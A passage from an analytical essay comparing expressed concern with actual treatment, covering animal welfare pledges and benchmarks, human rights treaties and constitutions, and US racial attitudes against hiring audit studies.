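| Policy commitments | 15% | 36–39% |
| Governance and management | 14% | 36–39% |
| Targets | 7% | 21–23% |
| Performance impact | 55% | 6–8% |
| Reducing reliance on animal foods | 9% | 9–11% |

Performance impact is the group of questions that comes closest to measuring treatment. Its 20 questions cover, for example, the proportions of a company's hens that live outside cages and of its pigs that have intact tails. The average score in 2025 was 8%. Each company also receives an impact rating from A to F based on these questions alone, and 120 of the 149 received an F, for scores below 11%. No company received an A, and only Fonterra, Marks & Spencer and Premier Foods received a B. The number of Fs has fallen slightly, from 126 in 2023.

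Meanwhile, 95% of the companies acknowledge farm animal welfare as a relevant business issue, and 45% describe animals as sentient. A company could therefore get quite a high inclusion score based on its reports even if its animals live no better than those of other companies.

Restaurants and bars have the widest gap between promises and results. In that sector, 81% of companies have set a target to stop using eggs from caged hens, compared with 73% of retailers and wholesalers and 58% of producers. Yet restaurants and bars have the lowest average impact score, at 5%, compared with 8% for retailers and 10% for producers. Romanowicz and colleagues point out that campaigners have focused on restaurant chains because the public knows them. Producers also have more control over their farms and better data about them, so some of the difference may come from what each kind of company can report.

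The Better Chicken Commitment is a more demanding promise. Companies that sign it agree to give meat chickens more space, use slower-growing breeds and adopt less painful methods of slaughter. The change of breed matters a great deal to the chicken because fast growth can damage its health and make it lethargic. It is also expensive, because a slower-growing bird eats for longer before it reaches the same weight. Of the 39 companies in the benchmark that have signed, only four (ALDI South, Carrefour, Marks & Spencer and Premier Foods) report that at least a substantial proportion of their chicken meets all three requirements. The original version of the pledge, in North America, had a deadline of 2024, but the European deadline was 2026, so not all of the other 35 companies had broken a promise when the assessors checked in late 2025.

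Some companies then dropped the promise before the deadline. In February 2026, eight businesses that own or franchise 18 restaurant brands, including KFC, Burger King and Nando's, left the Better Chicken Commitment, as Ryan (2026) reported in *18 major hospitality brands step back from Better Chicken Commitment*. They formed the Sustainable Chicken Forum, which promises to improve chicken welfare while considering environmental concerns and supply pressures. The forum's programme leaves out the move away from fast-growing breeds, according to Nation.Cymru's *Animal welfare row erupts as major food firms exit science-backed chicken pledge*. Public Sector Catering's *NGOs call out companies for backtracking on Better Chicken Commitments* (2026) reported that three welfare groups had published an open letter asking the companies to return.

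The companies' environmental argument has some merit, since extra feed means more farmland and emissions per kilogram of meat. Romanowicz and colleagues reply that supplies of suitable chicken are increasing and that the Netherlands and Norway have made significant progress. Either way, a word count would probably miss the withdrawal, because the companies expressed concern for chicken welfare in the same announcement in which they dropped their most expensive welfare promise.

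The benchmark's assessors read what companies publish and don't visit farms, so a company that keeps its animals well but publishes nothing will score close to zero. An F means that a company has yet to demonstrate better welfare, but it doesn't prove that its animals suffer more than others. Scores also depend on how the assessment is done. The average overall score fell from 35% in 2020 to 32% in 2021 because, according to the benchmark's website, BBFAW, a new method put more emphasis on performance and assessors interpreted company disclosures more strictly.

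Reading documents can also make a company look too good. The meat producer Cranswick suspended operations at a supplying farm in May 2025 after campaigners documented serious incidents in the handling and slaughter of animals. Reports of incidents at two more farms followed in August and September. In the 2025 benchmark, Cranswick's "impact" rating, which is itself partly a measure of text, rose from D to C. The higher rating can be consistent with the incidents, because it mostly reflects which housing and slaughter methods a company uses, not how workers behave on a particular day.

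Two groups that campaign against intensive farming, Compassion in World Farming and FOUR PAWS, help fund and design the benchmark, so they influence what counts as good performance. For example, the salmon criteria require more space than most certification schemes do. The groups' influence is less likely to explain the gap between companies' promises and results, because both are taken from the companies' own publications. If companies exaggerate their progress, the true gap is wider.

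### The European Union's promise to end cages

Governments also postpone promises about animals. In 2018 campaigners registered a European citizens' initiative, a formal petition to the European Commission, calling for a ban on cages for farm animals. It collected about 1.4 million signatures. On 30 June 2021 the Commission announced that it intended to propose, by the end of 2023, a ban covering every species in the petition.

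The Commission made no proposal by that date. In February 2024 it told the organisers in writing that it still intended to act, but gave no new date, so the organisers took it to court. On 25 November 2026 the General Court of the European Union ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to publish a new timeline (*European citizens’ initiative ‘End the Cage Age’*, 2026).

The ruling doesn't require the Commission to ban cages. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) explains that the duty to publish a timeline lasts only as long as the Commission intends to act. The Commission could therefore also comply by giving up the plan. The institute worries that the ruling might discourage the Commission from promising laws by a particular date in future.

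The Commission has since narrowed its plan. In July 2026 it said it would propose new rules for laying hens and meat chickens by the end of 2026 and for pigs by July 2027, but not for ducks or rabbits, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026). Its work programme for 2027, published in November, does not mention these revisions. The omission matters most for pigs, because the chicken proposals were due before the programme begins.

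FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reported that a leaked draft of the rules for poultry would give existing egg farms 12 years to remove their cages. If the law took effect in 2028, the last hens would leave their cages in 2040. A laying hen lives for about a year and a half, so about a dozen generations of hens would pass between the promise and the end of cages. The Commission is expected to present the proposal on 9 December 2026, and the text could still change. By the draft's estimate, the rules, which would also end the routine killing of male chicks, would add about 0.3 cents to the cost of producing an egg.

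Around 300 million animals in the EU are still kept in cages, according to *It's time to end cages*, a campaign page from Compassion in World Farming, the group that launched the petition. The Commission's 2021 announcement was an official, specific statement of concern for these animals, but more than five years later it has not led to any new law.

### Why concern changes so little on farms

Promises with distant deadlines are easy to make. A restaurant chain facing protests outside its branches can publish a pledge within days, and the protests stop. It doesn't have to pay for better eggs or chicken until years later, when prices may have risen and different managers may be in charge. *Industry and Investor Reflections on the BBFAW 2025 Report* (Amos, Sullivan and Button, 2026) describes companies that have postponed their deadlines, let commitments lapse or abandoned them. Unilever, Mondelēz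 and two large supermarket groups weakened or delayed their cage-free targets in 2025, citing cost and supply.

People also behave differently as citizens and as shoppers. Someone who signs a petition against cages wants a rule that would apply to every farm. In a supermarket, the same person chooses between two boxes of eggs at different prices, knowing that her choice will hardly affect how farmers keep hens. She can sincerely want a ban and still buy the cheaper box, which is one reason why honest survey answers can be a poor guide to sales.

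May and Kumar doubt that weakness of will explains everything. They argue that many meat eaters are not convinced they should eat less meat, partly because they find reasons to reject conclusions they dislike and partly because they look to what others do. Moral arguments can change behaviour somewhat. May and Kumar describe an experiment at the University of California, Riverside, in which researchers assigned more than 1,300 students to study an argument either for vegetarianism or for giving to charity. Those who studied the argument for vegetarianism bought about 7% less meat in the dining hall over the following weeks. That is a small reduction compared with the concern that surveys find, especially among students who had just studied the subject.

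Labels can satisfy people's concern without any change on the farm. Nearly all American livestock live in factory farms, but in surveys Bollard cites, most Americans agree that the animal products they buy usually come from humanely treated animals. He partly blames packaging, since leading brands of factory-farmed chicken carry phrases such as "humanely raised". A shopper who worries about chickens may choose such a brand and stop worrying. An inclusion score would count the label as a sign of concern, like the pork advertisements in the worked pig example, even though the label may help a farm avoid improving.

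Bollard attributes this mostly to public ignorance and apathy. Far less than 1% of the world's population works in factory farms and slaughterhouses, and visitors are rarely welcome on the farms. Everyone else can buy the products without seeing how the animals live, and he suspects most people would rather not know.

Rising chicken consumption increases the number of animals farmed. The average person ate 2.86 kg of chicken in 1961 and 16.96 kg in 2022, almost six times as much, according to Sentient Media, a news site about animal farming. Pork consumption rose much less, and consumption of most other meats hardly changed. A cow provides as much meat as well over a hundred chickens, so a family that replaces beef with chicken causes farmers to raise and kill many more animals. People often make that change for their health or the climate, without any ill will towards chickens.

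### Population, income and better housing

Population growth explains only part of the rise in slaughter counts. The world's population grew about 2.6-fold between 1961 and 2022, but total chicken consumption grew about 15-fold, so people also ate much more chicken each. Population growth accounts for more of the recent increase. It explains a little under half of the rise in 2024, when the number of land animals slaughtered grew by 1.85% and the population by 0.87%. Faunalytics finds that consumption per person is levelling off for beef and pork but still rising for chicken, duck and sheep.

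Higher incomes probably explain much of the rest. People who could rarely afford meat buy more of it when they become richer, which doesn't mean they care less about animals than their grandparents did. Growing concern may even have slowed the increase. Even if it has, the inclusion score is still a poor measure of treatment, because it is computed from words about pigs and chickens and leaves out wages and the price of meat, which may affect far more animals than sympathy does.

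Comparing English books with worldwide slaughter also isn't quite fair, since much of the growth in farming has been in countries where few people write in English. A better comparison would use only English-speaking countries, but on the available evidence they have done no better. The 99% estimate for factory farming is for the United States, which ranks high for land animals slaughtered per person, as do Canada and Australia. The number of chickens slaughtered per person is rising slightly on every continent except Africa, where it is flat.

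The strongest reason to doubt that treatment has simply worsened is that a slaughter count doesn't measure how animals live. If farmers kept twice as many hens but gave them all good lives, the count would double while treatment improved. Some conditions have improved. Sweden, Switzerland and Norway have banned farrowing crates, the metal enclosures in which a mother pig can't turn around, and several other countries plan to phase them out.

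Laying hens are the clearest example of improvement. In the United Kingdom, 52% of hens lived outside cages in 2017, and about 83% of egg production is now cage-free, according to *THL UK’s reflections on the Sustainable Chicken Forum*, by the campaign group The Humane League UK. If the flock stayed about the same size, the number of British hens in cages fell by nearly two-thirds. Across the EU, 34.5% of hens, or about 135 million birds, were still in cages in 2025.

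Company pledges probably contributed to this. Carrefour had moved 67% of its shell eggs to cage-free by mid-2025, and 90% in Europe. According to Amos and colleagues, its sustainability director credited consumer demand and campaigners, and said that cage-free eggs were still niche in much of Latin America. Of the 139 companies in the benchmark that use eggs, 96 have a cage-free target or have achieved one. Only 33 of those targets cover all of a company's products and countries, and 17 companies report that they have reached 100%. The EU's 2012 ban on barren battery cages also helped, so it's hard to say how much of the change would have happened without the pledges.

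Cage-free pledges have some advantages over general statements of concern. A buyer can easily check whether a hen lives in a cage, the extra cost per egg is fairly small, and campaigners publish lists of companies that miss their deadlines. The Better Chicken Commitment asks companies to switch to different breeds of meat chicken, which costs more, and only 20% of companies that sell chicken even report which breeds they use. Meat chickens outnumber laying hens by more than two to one at any given time, according to the Sentience Institute, and farmers slaughter them after a few weeks, so the gap over a year is far larger. The most progress has therefore been for laying hens, a minority of farmed chickens. Farmed fish, which may outnumber all farmed land animals, have benefited less. Only 25% of companies that sell farmed salmon report that any of their fish are stunned or killed by a humane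 method.

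## Human rights: treaties and constitutions that promised more than states delivered

Governments put many of their promises about people in treaties and constitutions. Unlike animals, people can take these promises to a court, a newspaper or a foreign government and demand that the state keep them, so even insincere promises may eventually improve how a state treats people.

### The Berlin Act and the Congo Free State

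On 26 February 1885, representatives of 14 states signed the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa*, a treaty on trade and shipping in the Congo River basin. None of them represented the people who lived there. The preamble still describes the signatories as "concerned" about how to further "the moral and material well-being of the native populations". In Article 6, every power with sovereign rights or influence in the region undertook to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes", to care for the improvement of "their moral and material well-being", and to help suppress slavery. The article also guaranteed Africans freedom of conscience and religious toleration.

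Article 6 contains almost exactly the kind of language that raises an inclusion score. "Native" is one of the 84 words that Leach and colleagues scored, and in Article 6 it appears four words from "care". The preamble and Article 6 contain forms of three of their five concern words ("concern", "care" and "help") and none of their indifference words. One treaty could hardly have changed the score for all English books, but in an embedding trained only on diplomatic texts, the Berlin Act would very likely have moved "native" closer to the concern words than earlier treaties about borders and tariffs had.

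Most of the Congo basin went to King Leopold II of Belgium, who ruled the Congo Free State as his own possession. Leopold's organisation accepted the Berlin Act on the day the others signed it. His government then claimed all the land it considered vacant and the wild rubber that grew there. When demand for rubber tyres rose sharply in the 1890s, officials and private companies gave villages quotas of rubber to collect. Armed men held women hostage until their husbands brought in enough, and soldiers burned villages and killed people who resisted. Some officers demanded a severed hand for every cartridge a soldier had fired, to prove he hadn't wasted it, and some soldiers cut hands from living people.

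Nobody had counted the Congo's population before Leopold's rule, so every estimate of the deaths is rough. The best-known figure, a loss of about ten million people, comes from *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) by the journalist Adam Hochschild. He based it on a Belgian commission, which judged in 1919 that the population had fallen by half, and a census in the 1920s, which found about ten million people. The figure includes deaths from hunger and disease as well as killings by soldiers, and it also reflects a fall in births.

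Other historians think the loss was much smaller, because the starting population is guesswork and epidemics such as sleeping sickness killed many people. Jan Vansina, a historian whose earlier work Hochschild relied on, later estimated that the population of one people, the Kuba, fell by about a quarter between 1900 and 1919, mainly through disease. If the whole territory had lost a quarter of its people instead of half, the loss would have been about 3.3 million. Deaths from disease are also hard to separate from deaths caused by forced labour, since people who fled into the forest without food were more likely to die when they fell ill. Even the lower estimates are compatible with forced labour and terror on a large scale.

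The Berlin Act gave the other signatories few ways to stop this. Article 8 assigned an international commission to supervise compliance with the Act's principles, but only where no power held sovereignty. Once other governments had recognised Leopold's state as sovereign, supervision there was largely left to him.

### Ratification and repression since 1960

Governments wrote many more human rights treaties after 1945, and researchers can now compare what a state has promised with what it does year by year. A state makes its promise binding by ratifying the treaty, which means formally agreeing to follow it. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, assembled data on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberty and the share of men in parliament for 166 countries between 1960 and 1999. For torture and fair trials, she scored countries using the US State Department's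 annual human rights reports.

Hathaway first checked whether countries that had ratified a treaty behaved as it required, and many did not. When each country was counted once per year, about 50% of those with no recorded genocide had ratified the Genocide Convention, compared with 47% of those with 64,000 to 128,000 recorded acts of genocide. In a later summary for general readers, Hathaway wrote that countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture had, on average, almost the same torture practices as countries that hadn't. The ratifiers included Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey, all with documented records of horrific abuse.

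However, some promises were more informative than others. Governments that accept Article 21 of the Torture Convention, which is optional, allow other states to file complaints against them. The table shows how often countries that scored at least 6 out of 10 for democracy accepted each commitment.

| Torture score (5 is worst) | Ratified the Torture Convention | Accepted Article 21 |
|---|---|---|
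| 1 | 49% | 42% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 8% |
| 5 | 51% | 2% |

You can infer almost nothing about whether police in one of these countries tortured people from its ratification of the convention, but you can infer quite a lot from its acceptance of Article 21, the complaints procedure, because a government that tortures has reason to fear complaints. Kant similarly thought the onlookers' sympathy for the French Revolution was good evidence because it was dangerous to express. An inclusion score probably wouldn't reflect the difference between ratifying the convention and accepting Article 21, since a clause about complaints procedures needn't contain any words of concern.

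These comparisons can't show whether treaties change behaviour. Peaceful, wealthy countries may both ratify more treaties and torture fewer people, whatever the treaties require. Hathaway therefore controlled for war, population, income, democracy, foreign aid and the previous year's score, among other things. She then tested whether countries' scores were better or worse than expected as time since ratification increased. She did not find that ratifying any of the treaties was reliably associated with better practices, and ratifying several appeared to be associated with worse ones.

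The evidence that ratification does harm is fragile. Hathaway found that ratifying the Genocide Convention was associated with significantly more recorded violations only when she controlled for fixed differences between countries, and ratifying the Torture Convention only when she did not. She also found some evidence that ratification was associated with better practices in full democracies. She warned that abusive governments might be more likely to ratify, or that outsiders might learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

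Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, found a more consistent pattern in data on 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They scored each state from 1 (systematic repression) to 5 (rare repression) on murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, using mainly the State Department's reports and secondarily Amnesty International's. States that had ratified more of six core UN treaties were more repressive, after controls for income, trade, population, democracy and past repression. The table gives their predictions for an average state with a typical number of links to international civil society.

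| | No treaties ratified | All six ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy: chance of widespread repression | 18% | 30% |
| Democracy: chance of rare repression | 15% | 7% |
| Autocracy: chance of widespread repression | 28% | 42% |
| Autocracy: chance of rare repression | 8% | 3% |

Guatemala, one of their examples, ratified the first of these six treaties in 1982, when its government was reportedly carrying out political murders on a large scale. It had ratified all six by 1992, and violations reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

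The predictions probably exaggerate the harm. The treaty on children's rights, the last of the six, came into force in 1990, so only the final decade of the data includes states with all six. Anything else that changed in that decade, including how monitors wrote their reports, could look like an effect of ratification. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui controlled for the year, in a model that also left out past repression, the estimated effect of treaties halved from −0.069 to −0.034 and was no longer statistically significant. There is therefore little evidence that ratification made states' treatment of people worse, and no evidence that it improved it.

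Hathaway argues that an abusive government might ratify a treaty against abuse because a treaty lets it express a position as well as creating obligations. When other countries reward the position and hardly anyone checks the conduct, ratifying is an easy way to relieve pressure for difficult reforms. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui add that ratification makes a government look legitimate, so outsiders find it harder to press for more. Goodhart's law applies to governments under these conditions, much as it does to call centres.

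### How reformers use empty promises

The campaign against Leopold shows how people can use a promise that its author does not intend to keep. E. D. Morel, who worked for a British shipping company, noticed that ships brought rubber and ivory from the Congo and took back little except guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying for the rubber, and became a full-time campaigner. In May 1903 the House of Commons called on the British government to consult the other signatories of the Berlin Act about abuses in the Congo. The consul Roger Casement then travelled inland and reported on hostage-taking and mutilation. Leopold had to hand the territory over to the Belgian state in 1908. The worst of the rubber terror subsided, although forced labour continued in other forms.

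The Berlin Act let Leopold's critics argue that his conduct concerned every government that had signed it. But they relied on more than Article 6. Article 5 forbade any power in the region to grant trade monopolies, and Morel argued that Leopold had done so by seizing the land and its produce. This argument appealed to merchants and governments with their own commercial interests. So it's hard to tell how much the language of concern for Africans achieved by itself, and in any case Leopold ruled for 23 years after the promise.

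In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons made the most thorough case that ratifying a treaty matters because of what it allows a country's own citizens to do. Ratification can put an issue on the national agenda, give lawyers something to cite in court, and encourage people to organise around a demand their government has already accepted. Simmons expected this to make little difference in stable democracies, where people already have most of these rights, or in stable autocracies, where organising is too dangerous. She found the clearest improvements in countries in between, where people had reasons to demand rights and some chance of success.

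Studies that average over every country can easily miss such an effect. If treaties help in a third of countries and do nothing in the rest, the average benefit may be too small to detect. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui themselves cite cases in which treaties or international pressure seem to have helped. After Japan ratified human rights treaties, it removed some legal barriers facing Koreans who lived there. The Torture Convention changed how Israel interrogated suspected terrorists. Activists in socialist countries used the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which their governments had signed, to press for political change.

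Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call their overall conclusion a "paradox of empty promises". They found that states were less repressive when their citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations. For an average autocracy that had ratified all six treaties, the predicted chance of widespread repression was 46% with no such memberships and 37% with many. They think these organisations use the treaties' legitimacy to pressure governments.

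This result doesn't quite establish the mechanism. The count of memberships isn't limited to human rights groups, and a government that lets its citizens join thousands of foreign organisations may already be more tolerant in ways the controls for income and democracy don't capture. Predicted repression also rises with the number of treaties at every level of membership, whereas if the leverage argument is right, treaties should be most useful where organisations are strongest. The case studies are better evidence because they trace who used which promise and how the government responded, but they are a selected group, since historians seldom write about treaties that nobody used.

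If the leverage argument is right, an inclusion score could be a poor measure of present treatment but still give some information about future treatment. How much it gives would depend on whether people are free to hold the state to its promises. The same clause on torture could be very informative in a country with independent lawyers and newspapers, and almost uninformative in one without them.

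### Stricter monitors and the appearance of stagnation

Researchers usually measure repression by converting reports from human rights monitors into scores, so their measure of treatment also depends on text. This can hide progress. Suppose a country's police tortured 1,000 people in 1980 and monitors heard about 100 of them. In 2010 the police tortured 400 people, but monitors heard about 200 of them because there were more local activists and better communications. The reports would describe twice as many victims, although the real number had fallen by 60%. Monitors may also start to count as abuse acts they once ignored, such as beatings during arrest.

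To check whether monitors pay more attention to countries after they ratify a treaty, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui drew a random sample of 15 states and compared the State Department's reports on torture three years before each state ratified the Torture Convention with those three years after. They saw no systematic change, but their published word counts suggest there was one. Excluding one state that had not ratified the convention, the average length of the torture section rose from 256 words to 551, and it grew in 11 of the 14 states. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that reports are longer where repression is worse, but the sections also grew in all eight countries whose repression score was the same before and after.

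The reports may have become longer and more detailed everywhere, regardless of ratification. That would still make it hard to compare the 1970s with the 1990s. The usual indicators showed no improvement in human rights practices over 35 years, even though monitoring had improved, more governments were elected and human rights norms had spread. *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss 2014) argued that practices had in fact improved, but the indicators missed this because monitors such as Amnesty International and the State Department had changed how they found and interpreted information about abuse.

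To separate the two changes, he used a latent-variable model, a statistical method that uses several things people can observe to estimate something they can't observe directly.

1. Assume that each country has a true level of respect for human rights in each year.
2. Collect many indicators of it. Some are scores that researchers coded from monitors' annual reports. Others are records of genocide and mass killing, which researchers go back and correct as new evidence comes to light.
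3. Give each indicator cutoffs, which are the levels of respect a country needs in order to get a better score.
4. Let the cutoffs for the report-based scores change from year to year, but keep the cutoffs for the records of killing fixed.
5. Find the levels of respect and the cutoffs that together best fit all the data.

For a single cutoff, the heart of the model is a formula like this:

chance of scoring above the cutoff = F(b × respect − cutoff)

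Here b is how strongly the indicator depends on respect, and F converts any number into a probability, so that F(0) is 50% and F(1) is about 73%. If b × respect is 1 for a country and the cutoff is 0, the country has a 73% chance of the better score. If monitors become stricter and the cutoff rises to 1, its chance falls to 50%, even though it treats people the same as before. It would have to raise b × respect to 2 to return to 73%. A country that improved by this amount while monitors became stricter would therefore appear not to have improved.

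The model uses records of killing as its baseline. If mass killings become rarer while the report-based scores stay flat, it estimates that monitors have become stricter. Fariss found almost no trend when he assumed that the monitors' standard stayed constant, and a clear improvement when he let it change. With the corrected scores, countries that had ratified the Torture Convention tended to show more respect for human rights. This weakens the claim that treaties made repression worse, though it doesn't prove that the convention helped.

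Critics object to the anchor. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov argued in 2018 that the model gives far too much weight to mass killing, which is rare, and too little to common abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. They replaced all the data on lesser abuses with random numbers and got the same improving trend. When they relaxed Fariss's assumptions so that every type of indicator could have a similar influence, the improvement disappeared. Fariss replied in 2019 that practices are improving, and defended the assumption that the monitors' standard had changed.

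Cingranelli and Filippov's test with random numbers is a serious challenge, because it suggests that the upward trend mainly reflects a decline in mass killing. That decline is an enormous improvement in treatment, but a government could stop massacring people and continue to torture prisoners at the same rate, which a single score for respect can't describe well.

Daniel Arnon, Peter Haschke and Baekkwan Park later looked for the change in standards directly. In *The Right Accounting of Wrongs* (2023), they used machine learning to study how the relationship between reports and scores had changed, and ran an experiment with the coders who score the reports. They found no sign that coders had become stricter, but they did find evidence of bias over time, which they traced to how monitors collect and write up information. This supports Fariss's suspicion about the reports themselves, though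 it can't show how much treatment has improved.

The flat scores that Hathaway and other researchers used may overstate the gap between what states promised and how they treated people. States promised more over time, and monitors judged them more strictly, so the gap could appear to widen even if treatment was slowly improving.

### Constitutions with long lists of rights

Constitutions can also promise rights that states don't deliver. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech, the press and assembly, and equal rights for citizens of every nationality and race. It prohibited arrest without a court decision or a prosecutor's approval. In 1937 and 1938, the state executed more than 680,000 people, according to the secret police's own records. Panels of officials condemned many of them without a proper trial, and some operations targeted national minorities such as Poles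 and Germans. The constitution also required citizens to use free speech in the interests of the working people, a restriction whose wording would probably count as another expression of concern in an inclusion score.

In *Sham Constitutions* (2013), David Law and Mila Versteeg tried to measure how far governments worldwide fell short of their constitutions' promises on three kinds of rights: protection from abuses such as torture, civil and political freedoms, and socioeconomic and group rights. Law explained in I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the problem of “sham constitutions”* (2012) that the lowest scores go to countries that promise a wide range of rights and fail to uphold them. Sudan came last, followed closely by Zimbabwe. Uganda wasn't among the worst 25, even though a Ugandan law lecturer had recently called its constitution a farce.

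A country with few constitutional promises can't score very badly on this measure, however it behaves. Suppose one state promises ten rights and upholds six, while another promises two and upholds one. The first has broken four promises and the second only one, but people in the first enjoy more rights. A ranking of shams therefore shows where constitutional text is most misleading, which isn't necessarily where people are treated worst. *The Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database* extends this kind of comparison to 175 countries between 1900 and 2020. It covers property rights and the rule of law, political rights, civil rights and basic human rights, with separate indicators of compliance.

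Long lists of rights may even make treatment worse. Chilton and Versteeg (2025), in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, note that the average number of rights in national constitutions has more than doubled since the Second World War. They counted how many of 102 possible rights each constitution included and compared the totals with Fariss's scores for up to 198 countries from 1946 to 2018. Countries at the 90th percentile for number of rights had scores about half a standard deviation worse than countries at the 10th. Because the scores allow for changing standards, stricter monitoring is unlikely to explain the result.

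Countries with bad records might write longer lists of rights, perhaps because their citizens have more abuses to complain about. To address this, Chilton and Versteeg also studied what happened after countries adopted new constitutions, using 96 cases. Where the new constitution was in the top quarter for number of rights, scores ended up about a third of a standard deviation lower than where it had fewer. This is better evidence than a simple comparison between countries, but governments don't choose the length of a constitution at random, and Chilton and Versteeg accept that they can't show definitively that the extra rights caused the decline.

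Chilton and Versteeg point out that no government has the resources to fulfil every right at once, and that rights often conflict. If a constitution contains only a few rights, people can easily see when the government violates one. If it contains dozens, the government can choose which to honour and use one right to justify violating another. A ban on torture may also start to look like an aspiration when it is listed beside a right to enjoy the city. Chilton and Versteeg found the government using some rights to justify violating others in Russia, whose 1993 constitution is in the top quarter for number of rights. After Vladimir Putin came to power, he cited religious freedom, human dignity and the protection of children, mothers and the family as reasons to restrict free speech and gender equality.

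The Russian case is a bigger problem for inclusion scores than ordinary hypocrisy. Leopold ignored the promises in the Berlin Act, but Putin used the language of protecting vulnerable people to take rights away. An inclusion score would count that language as concern, so the score would rise as officials made such arguments more often.

The kind of rights in a constitution may matter more than the number. In an earlier study of 186 countries, summarised by PoliSciData, Chilton and Versteeg found that rights people exercise through organisations do more good than rights that belong only to individuals. A trade union or a church can notice when the government breaks a promise, raise money and organise a protest, while a prisoner being tortured by the police usually can't. The finding fits Simmons's argument, because in both cases the promise helps when somebody can enforce it.

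The public doesn't seem to expect any trade-off. Chilton and Versteeg surveyed more than 4,000 Chileans in 2022, a few weeks before the country voted on a draft constitution with one of the longest lists of rights in the world. Most planned to reject the draft, and a majority of voters did. But respondents still thought that having more rights in a constitution was better, and did not believe that adding rights would weaken the protection of the others.

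## Racial equality in the United States: what people say and whom employers call back

Food companies and governments have often promised better treatment than they delivered, but in the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere found that American hotels and restaurants treated Chinese guests better than they said they would. Prejudice against Asians was common, so LaPiere expected many refusals when he toured the country with a Chinese couple. Only one of 251 establishments refused them service. Six months later he wrote to the same establishments to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests, and 118 of the 128 that replied said they would not.

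These businesses' letters suggested far worse treatment than the couple received. But the letter asked about a whole race, while the clerk at the desk saw two paying guests travelling with a white professor, and the person who answered the letter may not have been the clerk. Psychologists often cite LaPiere's article, *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934), as evidence that attitudes don't guide behaviour. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that this misreads him. LaPiere thought of an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, and he argued that questionnaires measure that tendency poorly, a weakness that word counts share.

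### What white Americans told pollsters

In 1944, 45% of white Americans agreed that Black people should have as good a chance as white people to get any kind of job. By 1972, 97% did, according to University of Illinois figures in HumanProgress' *Declining Racist Attitudes*. White approval of integrated schools rose from 32% in 1942 to 96% in 1995, and the share of white people willing to vote for a Black presidential candidate rose from 37% in 1958 to 95% in 1997.

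Support for acting against inequality rose much less than support for equality in principle. In *Racial Attitudes in America* (1997), Howard Schuman and colleagues separated questions about principles from questions about putting them into practice. For example, they distinguished asking whether Black and white children should go to the same schools from asking whether the federal government should ensure that they do. Large majorities of white Americans came to agree with the principles, but their support for federal action on jobs, schools and housing remained ambiguous, as The American Prospect's *Polling Prejudice* (2011) put it.

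Someone can, without hypocrisy, want employers to treat everyone equally and still distrust the federal government. But that distrust probably doesn't fully explain the gap between support for equality in principle and support for policies to promote it. According to *Principle-Policy and Principle-Personal Gaps in Americans' Diversity Attitudes*, Americans also support diversity in principle more than they feel close to people from diverse backgrounds, and those with a large gap between principle and policy are likely to have a large gap here too. The policy gap has narrowed among white Democrats, whose support for policies to promote racial equality has increased so much that it sometimes rivals Black Americans' support, according to *The Polls-Trends*. Heightened racial resentment and continued opposition temper that change.

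Some of the rise in support for equality may reflect what people feel able to say to an interviewer. Krysan and Moberg (2016), who updated Schuman and colleagues' data, describe the trends as changes in norms about acceptable answers. They count this as a real change in the country's racial climate, even if white people's private feelings stayed the same. That seems right, but it does little for Black applicants if employers have changed only what they say.

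### Ethnic stereotypes in books

Historical text can also mislead about how people are treated, even though it wasn't written to answer an interviewer. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2018), Nikhil Garg and colleagues used embeddings from successive decades to find the adjectives most closely associated with surnames common in particular ethnic groups. The adjectives for Asian surnames included "barbaric" and "cruel" in 1910, and "inhibited" and "passive" by 1990. The later words are less hostile, but an employer who thinks of Asian applicants as passive may still not want to hire one as a manager.

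Tessa Charlesworth, Aylin Caliskan and Mahzarin Banaji found a similar mixture of change and persistence in *Historical Representations of Social Groups Across 200 Years of Word Embeddings from Google Books* (2022), which covered 14 groups, including Black, white and Asian people, between 1800 and 1999. At least half of the words most strongly associated with a group typically changed from one decade to the next, but their average positivity or negativity generally persisted. Writers replaced old insults with new insults and old compliments with new compliments. These findings are much less encouraging than the surveys, and they suggest that a score based on a fixed list of insults could improve simply because those insults went out of fashion.

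### How an audit study works

Discrimination in hiring is hard to observe. Employers may hide it or be unaware of it, and rejected applicants rarely learn why. Quillian and Hexel (2016), in *Trends and Patterns in Racial Discrimination in Hiring in America, 1974-2015*, point out that the number of formal complaints depends partly on how easy it is to complain. Researchers can compare the employment of Black and white workers with similar qualifications, but they may mistake the effect of something they couldn't measure for discrimination.

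An audit study avoids this problem with an experiment. Researchers write fictitious résumés of equal strength and randomly assign each one a name common among either white people or Black people. They send the résumés to real employers and count callbacks, meaning invitations to an interview or requests for more information. Because the names are assigned at random, a consistent difference in callbacks is very likely a response to the name. In an older version, trained testers of different races apply in person with matched qualifications.

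Researchers usually summarise the result as a ratio:

discrimination ratio = (white callbacks / white applications) / (Black callbacks / Black applications)

If the ratio is 1.5, a Black applicant has to send 50% more applications than a white applicant to expect the same number of callbacks.

A name may also suggest a poor or uneducated family, so employers could be reacting to class. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, the economists Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) checked whether employers treated first names of the same race and sex differently, as they might if some names sounded poorer. They found no significant differences, which suggests that the names mainly conveyed race and sex.

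### No visible change since 1989

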